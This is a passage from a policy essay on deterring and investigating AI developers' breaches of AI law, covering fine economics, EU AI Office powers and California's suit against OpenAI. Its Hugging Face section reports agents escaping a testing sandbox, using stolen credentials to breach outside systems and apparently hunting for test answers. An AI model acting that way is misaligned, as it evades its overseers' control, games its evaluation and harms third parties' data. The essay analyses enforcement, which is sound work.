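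Developers also have a constitutional right to due process, meaning a fair procedure before the state takes away something they are entitled to. Mark and Scher expect this to cause little trouble, provided the law specifies exactly when a developer becomes entitled to train or release its model. A company has a weak claim to a hearing while it waits for approval and a strong one once it holds a licence. Officials don't always have to hold the hearing before they act. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy a cold-storage company's rotting poultry without a prior hearing, because the food was dangerous and the owner could sue afterwards. A statute could treat the emergency withdrawal of a model in the same way, and a mistaken withdrawal would be easier to reverse than the destruction of food, because officials can switch a model back on.

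## Setting penalties large enough to deter

Even a developer that accepts the state's authority may decide that breaking the law is worth the penalty. Suppose a valid law requires the six-week cyberattack test before release, and a developer expects an extra $200 million in profit from skipping the test and reaching the market before its rival. It will compare that gain with the fine and the chance of having to pay it.

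### When a fine outweighs the gain

The standard model of this choice comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968. Becker set aside theories about what makes people criminals and assumed that they commit an offence when they expect it to pay better than the alternatives. A simple version needs only these quantities:

- G is the gain from the offence.
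- F is the fine.
- p is the chance that the state catches and punishes the offender.

With probability p the offender ends up with G - F, and otherwise it keeps all of G. The average result is:

p(G - F) + (1 - p)G = G - pF

The offence doesn't pay if this is below zero, so a fine deters when:

pF > G

The left side is the expected penalty. Dividing both sides by p shows that the fine must be larger than G/p. For the developer with $200 million to gain, the required fine rises quickly as p falls:

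| Chance that the state catches and punishes the breach | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| **100%** | $200 million |
| **50%** | $400 million |
| **20%** | $1 billion |
| **5%** | $4 billion |
| **1%** | $20 billion |

It is easy to overestimate p, because officials who notice a breach must still bring a case and win it. If they have a 50% chance of noticing the skipped test, a 50% chance of bringing a case once they notice, and an 80% chance of winning it, p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%.

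The formula also assumes that the developer keeps its gain even if it is caught. If a court takes away the gain as well, the fine only has to exceed G(1 - p)/p. At a 50% chance of punishment, that halves the required fine to $200 million, but at 5% the fine must still exceed $3.8 billion. American regulators have sometimes removed part of the gain by making a company delete software. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Deleting a frontier model would be a much heavier loss, but the developer would keep what it had learned from building it.

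The effect of a penalty also depends on a company's attitude to risk. For a company that cares only about the average result, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. A cautious company responds more to the larger fine, and one that likes risk responds more to the higher chance. Becker noted that people with experience in the courts usually think certainty deters more than severity, which in his model would mean that offenders like risk. Founders who have bet everything on winning a technological race may well like it too.

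A regulator will rarely know how much a developer stands to gain, but it may be able to estimate the harm. Becker thought an efficient fine should cover the harm from an offence and the cost of catching the offender, so that people break the rule only when they gain more than everyone else loses. Suppose skipping the test creates a 1% chance of a cyberattack that does $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million, so if the chance of punishment is 20%, the fine should be at least $2.5 billion, well above the $1 billion needed to cancel the developer's gain.

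### What the laws and bills threaten

Most existing penalties for AI developers are far smaller than this:

| Law or bill | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with the main duties a year later |
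| **EU AI Act** | For general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| **South Korea's AI Basic Act** | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 | In force, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| **US export control law** | Civil: about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Criminal: up to $1 million and 20 years in prison | In force |
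| **Hawley-Blumenthal bill** | At least $1 million a day | Not passed |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Up to 20 years in prison, and the "corporate death penalty" | Not passed |

Published accounts of New York's law disagree about the maximum penalties. The law firm Alston & Bird gives $10 million and $30 million, the amounts in the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the later amendment cut both figures by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains these lower amounts. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest" and reported that Hochul had pushed for lower penalties.

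California's legislators made the same cut, reducing the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that the vetoed SB 1047 had instead tied penalties to the cost of computing, with maximums of 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a training run that cost $167 million, these would have been about $17 million and $50 million. Such a penalty grows with the size of the run but falls when chips get cheaper.

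All three states penalise similar failures, such as not publishing a required document or not reporting a safety incident. Illinois can also fine a developer that doesn't get its annual audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. But the penalty sections cover only large frontier developers, so they set no fine for a smaller one that fails to publish its required report on a frontier model. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so p depends heavily on that office's budget and priorities.

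New York also has a rule that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The fine for breaking this rule is $1,000 a day, so a developer that ignored it for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share. An amendment to the Illinois bill used the same daily amount.

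The European Union can impose much larger fines, of up to 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says a provider can be fined merely for refusing to give the AI Office information or access to a model. This stops providers from escaping punishment by withholding evidence and paying a small fine for obstruction.

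Penalties under American export law depend on how a court counts violations, so they could be much larger than they first appear beside the European rules. If a court treated each foreign user's access to a model as a separate unlawful export, 10,000 foreign users could expose a developer to $3.75 billion in civil penalties. That risk may help explain why Anthropic obeyed the June letter despite doubting its basis. Penalties under state AI laws are less likely to multiply this way, since one missing report would most naturally count as one violation.

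The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sets a minimum daily fine instead of a maximum, according to the text on congress.wiki, so a court could presumably impose more. But Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, so neither the testing nor the fine would have applied to them.

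### Comparing fines with revenue

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. Over 92 days, that is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute. At that rate, the penalties compare as follows:

| Sanction | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| **California's maximum fine** | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| **New York's or Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation** | $3 million | 23 minutes |
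| **100 days of the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum** | $100 million | 13 hours |
| **3% of a year's revenue** | $2 billion | 11 days |
| **18-day withdrawal that stops 10% of revenue** | $330 million | 1.8 days |
| **18-day withdrawal that stops all revenue** | $3.3 billion | 18 days |

These comparisons slightly understate how much the fines would hurt, because revenue isn't profit. A $2 billion fine would be very painful for a company that spends nearly everything it earns on chips and salaries, though California's fine would still be trivial.

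The cost of a withdrawal depends on how much business stops. Anthropic's 18-day withdrawal in June covered two models, and customers could switch to its other models. An outsider can't tell what share of revenue the company lost, and it was earning less per day in June than in the autumn. At the autumn rate, an 18-day withdrawal would cost more than the maximum European fine only if it stopped at least 61% of revenue. Stopping 1% would still cost $33 million, 33 times California's maximum fine.

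The European maximum is a weaker deterrent for a company that is growing quickly, because the law bases it on turnover from the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it had earned at that rate all year, its turnover would have been $5.6 billion, and a 3% fine in 2026 would have come to $168 million. That is less than one day's revenue at the rate the company had reached by that autumn. Legislators could fix this by basing the maximum on turnover from the latest four quarters.

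### Where fines fail

Fines deter poorly when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. If the developer in the cyberattack example were a start-up with $300 million in assets, a court could take no more than that. Skipping the test would create an expected harm of $500 million, but the company would face only a 1% chance of losing $300 million, which is an expected loss of $3 million. The law professor Steven Shavell analysed this in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986).

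The state can reduce the problem by punishing the start-up for skipping the test, whether or not an attack follows. A fine for the breach can be small enough for the start-up to pay and likely enough to deter it. Legislators could also require developers to buy insurance before release, as operators of American nuclear plants must. An insurer would have a reason to ask about the test, though it would struggle to price the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

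A large company can also ignore a large fine if the prize is big enough. Suppose a developer believes that cutting safety work raises its chance of winning a trillion-dollar market by five percentage points, for an expected gain of $50 billion. Even with an 80% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $62.5 billion to deter it, or about eleven months of Anthropic's revenue at the autumn rate. The fine might also make little difference to the developer's final position, since it could afford to pay if it won the race and may already be bankrupt if it lost.

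Delay weakens the threat further. The European Commission opened its investigation into Google's shopping service in 2010, fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a fine seven years away counts for about half as much. A developer that expects AI to transform the economy within three years might discount such a fine almost completely.

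Companies can sometimes pass fines on to their customers. A fine for one past breach is hard to pass on, because the developer presumably already charges its most profitable price. But if every developer expects to pay $1 million a day, the fine works like a tax, and all of them can raise prices. A developer with Anthropic's revenue would cover the fine by raising prices about 0.5%.

A low fine can encourage breaches by making them seem like something a company can pay for. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested this at ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting until the fine made the extra time seem like a service they were paying for. AI companies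 differ from parents, but an engineer who objects to skipping a required test will find it harder to persuade the company if the finance department has already budgeted $1 million for the fine.

Enormous fines with very few inspections would save the state money, since larger fines cost it little and more inspectors cost a lot, but they may not deter. Becker pointed out that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high, so p in his formula can fall as F rises. A $400 million fine with a 50% chance of punishment has an expected cost of $200 million. If legislators raise the fine to $4 billion and the chance drops to 4%, the expected cost falls to $160 million.

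Officials may hesitate for good reasons. After a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, the firm gave up auditing public companies and collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the jobs of its 28,000 American employees. The "corporate death penalty" in Sanders's bill would raise fears of wider harm, because hospitals and banks might depend on the punished company's models. A developer that understands this may doubt that officials would carry out the threat.

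### Daily fines, personal liability and suspension

A daily fine gives a developer a reason to stop a breach that has already begun. Before legislators raised the maximums, Illinois environmental law allowed fines of up to $50,000 for a violation and another $10,000 for each day it continued, according to Scott in *Illinois Increases Maximum Civil Penalties for Environmental Violations*. A factory that broke the law for 100 days could have owed about $1.05 million, slightly more than Illinois can fine the largest AI developers for a first violation.

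The daily fine must still exceed what the developer earns from another day of breaking the law. One way to ensure this is to increase the fine over time. A fine that started at $1 million and doubled every day would reach $512 million on the tenth day. Such a fine would also need a ceiling. A Russian court once ordered Google to restore blocked television channels and doubled its daily fine every week. By October 2024 the reported total was about two undecillion roubles, a 37-digit number that Google was plainly not going to pay.

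Personal liability penalizes the people who make the decision. Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the executive who skipped the test may already have collected a bonus for the launch. A company can often cover an executive's fine too, but the executive has to serve a prison sentence personally. Export law already allows prison sentences for individuals, but the penalty sections of the state AI laws do not.

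Investigators often can't show which person in a large company knew what. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addresses this by making chief executives of public companies personally certify their financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate. An AI law could require a named executive to certify that a required test took place. Certification would not guarantee convictions. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the act, although several subordinates had pleaded guilty. Harsh personal penalties could also discourage employees from putting their worries in writing, which would make breaches harder to prove.

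Suspending a licence penalises a company in proportion to its size, since each day of a full suspension costs it a day's revenue. It also works against a start-up with no money to pay a fine. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken export law and then lied about disciplining the staff involved. ZTE had survived a penalty of about $1.2 billion the year before, but it stopped its main operations within a month of the ban. The ban was so severe that the government did not want to keep it. President Trump intervened, and in July the department lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, $400 million in escrow and a new board.

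A narrower suspension may be easier to sustain. The state could leave a developer's existing models running but bar it from releasing new ones for a time. Customers would lose little, but the developer would lose the lead it had gained by cheating. Becker's condition still applies when gains and penalties are measured in weeks. If skipping the test gains six weeks and the chance of punishment is 50%, the bar must last more than 12 weeks. This suits a technological race better than a fine because the state doesn't have to work out what winning is worth. The bar would be little use if the developer had already won the market with the non-compliant model, or if that model's weights were public.

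### Moving from warnings to harsher sanctions

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, recommends that regulators start with persuasion and become harsher only if the company doesn't cooperate. It arranges the sanctions in a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with advice, and some go on to a warning letter. Above that come civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and finally its permanent loss.

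Ayres and Braithwaite thought companies had mixed motives. Punishing every honest mistake will make a well-meaning company defensive, but a cynical company will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Starting gently lets the regulator find out which kind of company it is dealing with. Gentle sanctions work because the company can see that continued refusal will lead to severe ones.

The European AI Office seems to be following a similar approach. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the provider. If that doesn't resolve its concerns, it can demand documents, evaluate the model, order corrective measures and impose fines. In serious cases it can have the model withdrawn from the market.

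California's pyramid is much shorter, since the penalty section of SB 53 gives the attorney general nothing harsher than a $1 million fine for each violation. The federal government lacked intermediate powers in June, when it could only plead with Anthropic or impose a sanction that took two models away from every customer. An order to limit the affected feature while both sides tested the jailbreak might have secured the repair with much less disruption.

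Graduated sanctions depend on the regulator being able to act again if the first sanction fails. That is a reasonable expectation when a report is late or a safety framework is badly written. But if a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, millions of people might download it before the regulator can do more than send a warning letter. Escalation is also slow, and a developer could replace its model before officials had moved beyond warnings. An AI regulator would need the power to start with severe sanctions when a breach can't be undone, and the law would need to define those breaches in advance.

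### Evidence from other industries

Becker cited early studies of seven crimes, including murder and car theft, in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the length of the sentence. Research on pollution and workplace safety is a better guide to how companies behave.

Inspections can help even when the resulting fines are small. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied random safety inspections in dangerous Californian industries, comparing inspected workplaces with similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Because the workplaces were selected at random, this is strong evidence that the inspections caused the improvement.

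But inspectors seem to need the power to punish. Amelia Haviland and colleagues (2012) found that inspections of Pennsylvanian factories cut injuries by 19% to 24% a year over the next two years if they led to a penalty, but had no detectable effect otherwise. This comparison is less reliable than the Californian one because penalised factories, where inspectors find more wrong, may differ from the others.

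News of a fine can also influence companies that weren't fined. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine in a state reduced violations there by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Matthew Johnson (2020) found a similar effect after the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about large penalties. One press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have.

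Some evidence also supports graduated sanctions. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020) built a statistical model of how American factories respond to air pollution rules, under which repeat violators face more inspections and higher fines. They estimated that without this escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total in fines. Much of the deterrence came from the threat of becoming a "high priority violator", before the agency had to collect any fines.

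These industries have thousands of sites and frequent, measurable violations, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. That makes inspection cheaper, because a regulator could keep staff at every major developer. News of a fine should also spread more easily, since each company watches the others closely. But breaking the rules could give an AI developer a lead in the race for a trillion-dollar market, a much larger gain than a paper mill gets from exceeding its pollution limit, so a fine that deterred the mills might not deter the developer.

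The research favours inspection backed by penalties that companies notice, and American states currently have neither in full for AI. Hiring more investigators could raise the chance of punishment from 5% to 50%. With California's maximum for one violation, this would raise the expected penalty from $50,000 to $500,000, compared with the $200 million that the developer hopes to gain by skipping its test.

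## Investigating a known developer

To punish a developer for skipping a required test, a state must prove that the test never took place. The evidence is inside the company, in test logs, staff messages and the model itself. In the second half of 2026, two governments gained or used powers to obtain such evidence. The European Union started enforcing its AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, under a procedure written for the purpose. California sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws much older than the AI industry.

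### The European procedure

The AI Office can become suspicious of a developer in several ways. Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents. Article 89 lets companies that build products on a model complain about its developer. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can issue a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU.

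Say that a business customer complains that a developer released a model without the cyberattack test its safety framework requires. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Office can use in turn. The European Commission, of which the Office is part, can fine a developer for resisting any of them:

| Power | Article | What officials can demand | Refusals that can bring a fine on their own |
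|---|---|---|---|
| **Information request** | 91 | Technical documents, model reports and other evidence of compliance | Not answering, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
| **Evaluation** | 92 | Access to the model, including its source code | Not giving access |
| **Corrective measures** | 93 | Compliance, steps to reduce risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Not carrying out the measures |

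A formal information request must state its purpose and set a deadline. Here officials would want the original, dated test logs. If the developer ignored the request, the Commission could fine it without finding out whether the test took place.

The Office can move on to evaluating the model if the documents don't settle whether the developer complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint experts from the scientific panel, who could run the cyberattack test themselves. The Office would still need the logs, because the experts' results would show how dangerous the model is now but not whether the developer had tested it before release.

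Under Article 93, officials can require the developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, they can make it restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. They can order it to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Before demanding measures, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to European competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

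Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. It must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The developer then has about two months to challenge the decision at the EU's General Court, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

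A legal challenge doesn't automatically suspend the decision. A developer that wanted to keep selling a model after a withdrawal order would have to persuade the court to suspend the order while the case continued. That ruling could matter more than the final judgment, because the model would probably be obsolete by then.

### The AI Office since August

Since its powers took effect, the Office has sent information requests to developers of advanced models and to more than 30 companies. Christoph had argued in May that a broad early round of requests would reveal gaps in compliance before companies came to treat them as normal. Sending the requests takes the Office little work, but checking the answers is much harder because someone has to compare them with what happened inside each company.

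Developers can reduce this scrutiny by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. The Commission says it will place more trust in signatories and that others can expect more requests for information. Meta has not signed, so how officials treat it will show other companies whether signing is worthwhile.

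The main duties in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, began to apply to those platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X that December and fined it €120 million in December 2025. If the AI Office took equally long over a model released in August 2026, the developer might have replaced the model several times before paying anything. Christoph thinks the early proceedings still had an effect, because platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

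The Office also has fewer people for the work. The Commission put the Office's whole staff at more than 125 in 2025, but their work also includes promoting AI research and industry. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small, and says even fewer outside experts are qualified to evaluate those models. He cites a report by the policy think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. However, a single office deals with these developers, whereas 27 national authorities share enforcement of the EU's privacy law, and some have too few staff or apply the rules inconsistently.

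Legislators have delayed other parts of the Act but not this one. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will start in December 2027 or later. Separately, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act mainly regulates models that developers place on the European market. It is less clear how far the Office could investigate a model that a developer was only testing on its own computers. In July, a model at that stage caused the best-documented loss of control so far.

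### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, because a test can't measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to attack. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages.

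The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through the company's research network to a computer that could connect to the internet. Then they used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test. METR, which published its own investigation in August, thought most of the agents were trying to learn how the test was scored.

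About 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). They took roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models or data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Until then, no inspector could have learned about the intrusion from OpenAI.

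### From subpoena to lawsuit

State attorneys general reacted before any federal regulator took OpenAI to court. On 3 August, 15 states sent the company a letter demanding answers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, as the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced.

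California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. OpenAI had announced five days earlier that it was pausing the training of its most capable models. It ended the pause on 1 October.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In response to his subpoena, OpenAI had supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages sent to people outside the company. A company may have good reasons to resist a subpoena, such as protecting trade secrets or details that would help other attackers. But outsiders had already seen these messages, which could reveal little about what OpenAI's own staff knew.

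The Commission could have fined a developer for incomplete answers under Article 101. In California, the usual remedy is to ask a judge to order compliance, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys that order. Bonta instead sued OpenAI 47 days after serving the subpoena. The lawsuit gives his lawyers another way to get the evidence, by demanding documents and questioning OpenAI's employees under oath.

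OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On Xinhua's figures, more than 50 were undisclosed. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes all of them as undisclosed, but that can't be right, because the Hugging Face intrusion was public.

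The number of incidents alone is a poor measure of the danger, because an agent that visits a forbidden website and one that steals health records could each count as one incident. But some known cases were serious. According to the complaint, agents also got into foreign government databases holding health information, and a group of them obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

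### Why the case rests on older laws

California already had SB 53, the country's first law on frontier models, but the front of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Gaps in SB 53 probably explain much of this choice. The law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. KQED reports that an incident qualifies only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the theft of five datasets falls far short of that.

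KQED also says that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which is more open to argument. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but makes an exception for tests designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exception doesn't apply. The lawyer would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

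Another part of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, fits the case better. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring its framework called for. But developers can dispute what their frameworks require. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released another model, GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026).

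A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Californian courts treat a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice. Bonta's remaining allegations are that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight, which could be unfair, and that it misled the public about its safeguards, which could be fraudulent.

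The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, but under the older laws Bonta is asking the court to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models and to make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. A judge could, for example, order OpenAI to run its hacking tests only on machines that cannot reach the internet. Such an order would work much like a licence condition, but it would bind only OpenAI.

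The civil penalties could be trivial or very large. The maximum is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each person a misleading statement reached, the total could be thousands of times higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge had counted individual marketing communications.

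### The arguments on each side

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI has also said it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

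Pusateri is right that the problem is wider. Four nonprofit groups sued five developers, including OpenAI, on 12 November under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including a false report to Philadelphia police that news outlets traced to an Anthropic model. But other companies' violations wouldn't excuse OpenAI's. Bonta also has a particular reason to pursue OpenAI if he can prove that it broke specific promises about monitoring.

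The nuisance claim seems harder to win. Bonta has to show that OpenAI interfered with a right that the public shares, but the agents attacked one company and a limited number of other targets. He argues that any device connected to the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control. OpenAI can reply that it has since fixed the flaws and that a court therefore has nothing left to stop.

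Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for having promoted lead paint for home use decades earlier. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment over opioid marketing because it thought the trial judge had stretched nuisance law too far. The claim about misleading statements is a more familiar kind, and its strength depends on what OpenAI promised and what its records show.

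The other incidents could help Bonta's case even if failing to publish them was not illegal in itself. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of them, even to the state. But a company that told the public its tests were under control while it knew of dozens of failures may have misled people.

### Learning what happens inside a company

Officials depend heavily on developers' own incident reports. The European code of practice sets deadlines for these, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A deadline is useful only if the developer notices the incident and it meets the legal definition of one. Even then, the report may not reach the people affected. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian health data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

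OpenAI itself has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company's proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, although officials could take the latter as a warning that a worse escape was likely.

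Punishment can also discourage reporting. If developers expect every admission to become evidence in a lawsuit, they may investigate less or describe incidents more vaguely. The United States reduces this problem in aviation with a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing reports. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect developers that promptly report near misses and still hold liable those that hide them.

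Employees can tell officials what a company leaves out. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain staff who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or managers about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a problem might not qualify. The EU opened its own channel for AI whistleblowers in 2025 and extended its general whistleblower protections to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026.

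Even a brave employee can report only what someone at the company has noticed. METR testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If such a monitor misses an escape, there may be no human witness. An employee may also see one alarming message without knowing how the company dealt with it, so officials need to check a tip against the records before acting on it.

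Auditors can examine records systematically. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers, but each developer chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset its client. Financial auditing has long had the same problem. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade before it emerged in 2020 that €1.9 billion of Wirecard's cash probably did not exist. An AI auditor could make a similar mistake by accepting a developer's summary of its monitoring without checking the original logs.

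Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than an annual auditor. On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would assess its systems during pre-release testing. According to the announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each will work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI set up the programme voluntarily, so it does not replace a regulator's legal right to evidence.

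The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They are federal employees, and plant owners cannot choose which areas they see. This is a better model for a licensing regime than evaluators who depend on a company's permission, but inspectors can still miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, resident inspectors missed for years that acid was eating into the reactor vessel's steel lid. By the time workers found the hole in 2002, the acid had gone almost all the way through part of the lid.

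These sources have different weaknesses, so a regulator learns most by comparing them. If a developer reports no incidents for a year while an employee describes three and a victim describes another, officials know which logs to request. They also need staff who can understand the logs. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

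### Federal attempts to override state laws

State investigations depend on the federal government leaving states free to regulate AI, and some federal politicians have tried to take that freedom away. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban. The Senate drafted a milder version that used federal broadband money to put pressure on states, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill.

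President Trump tried another method that December. In an executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Threatening to withhold money pressures states over the laws they pass, as do the highway grants that philosophers discuss as a possible case of coercion.

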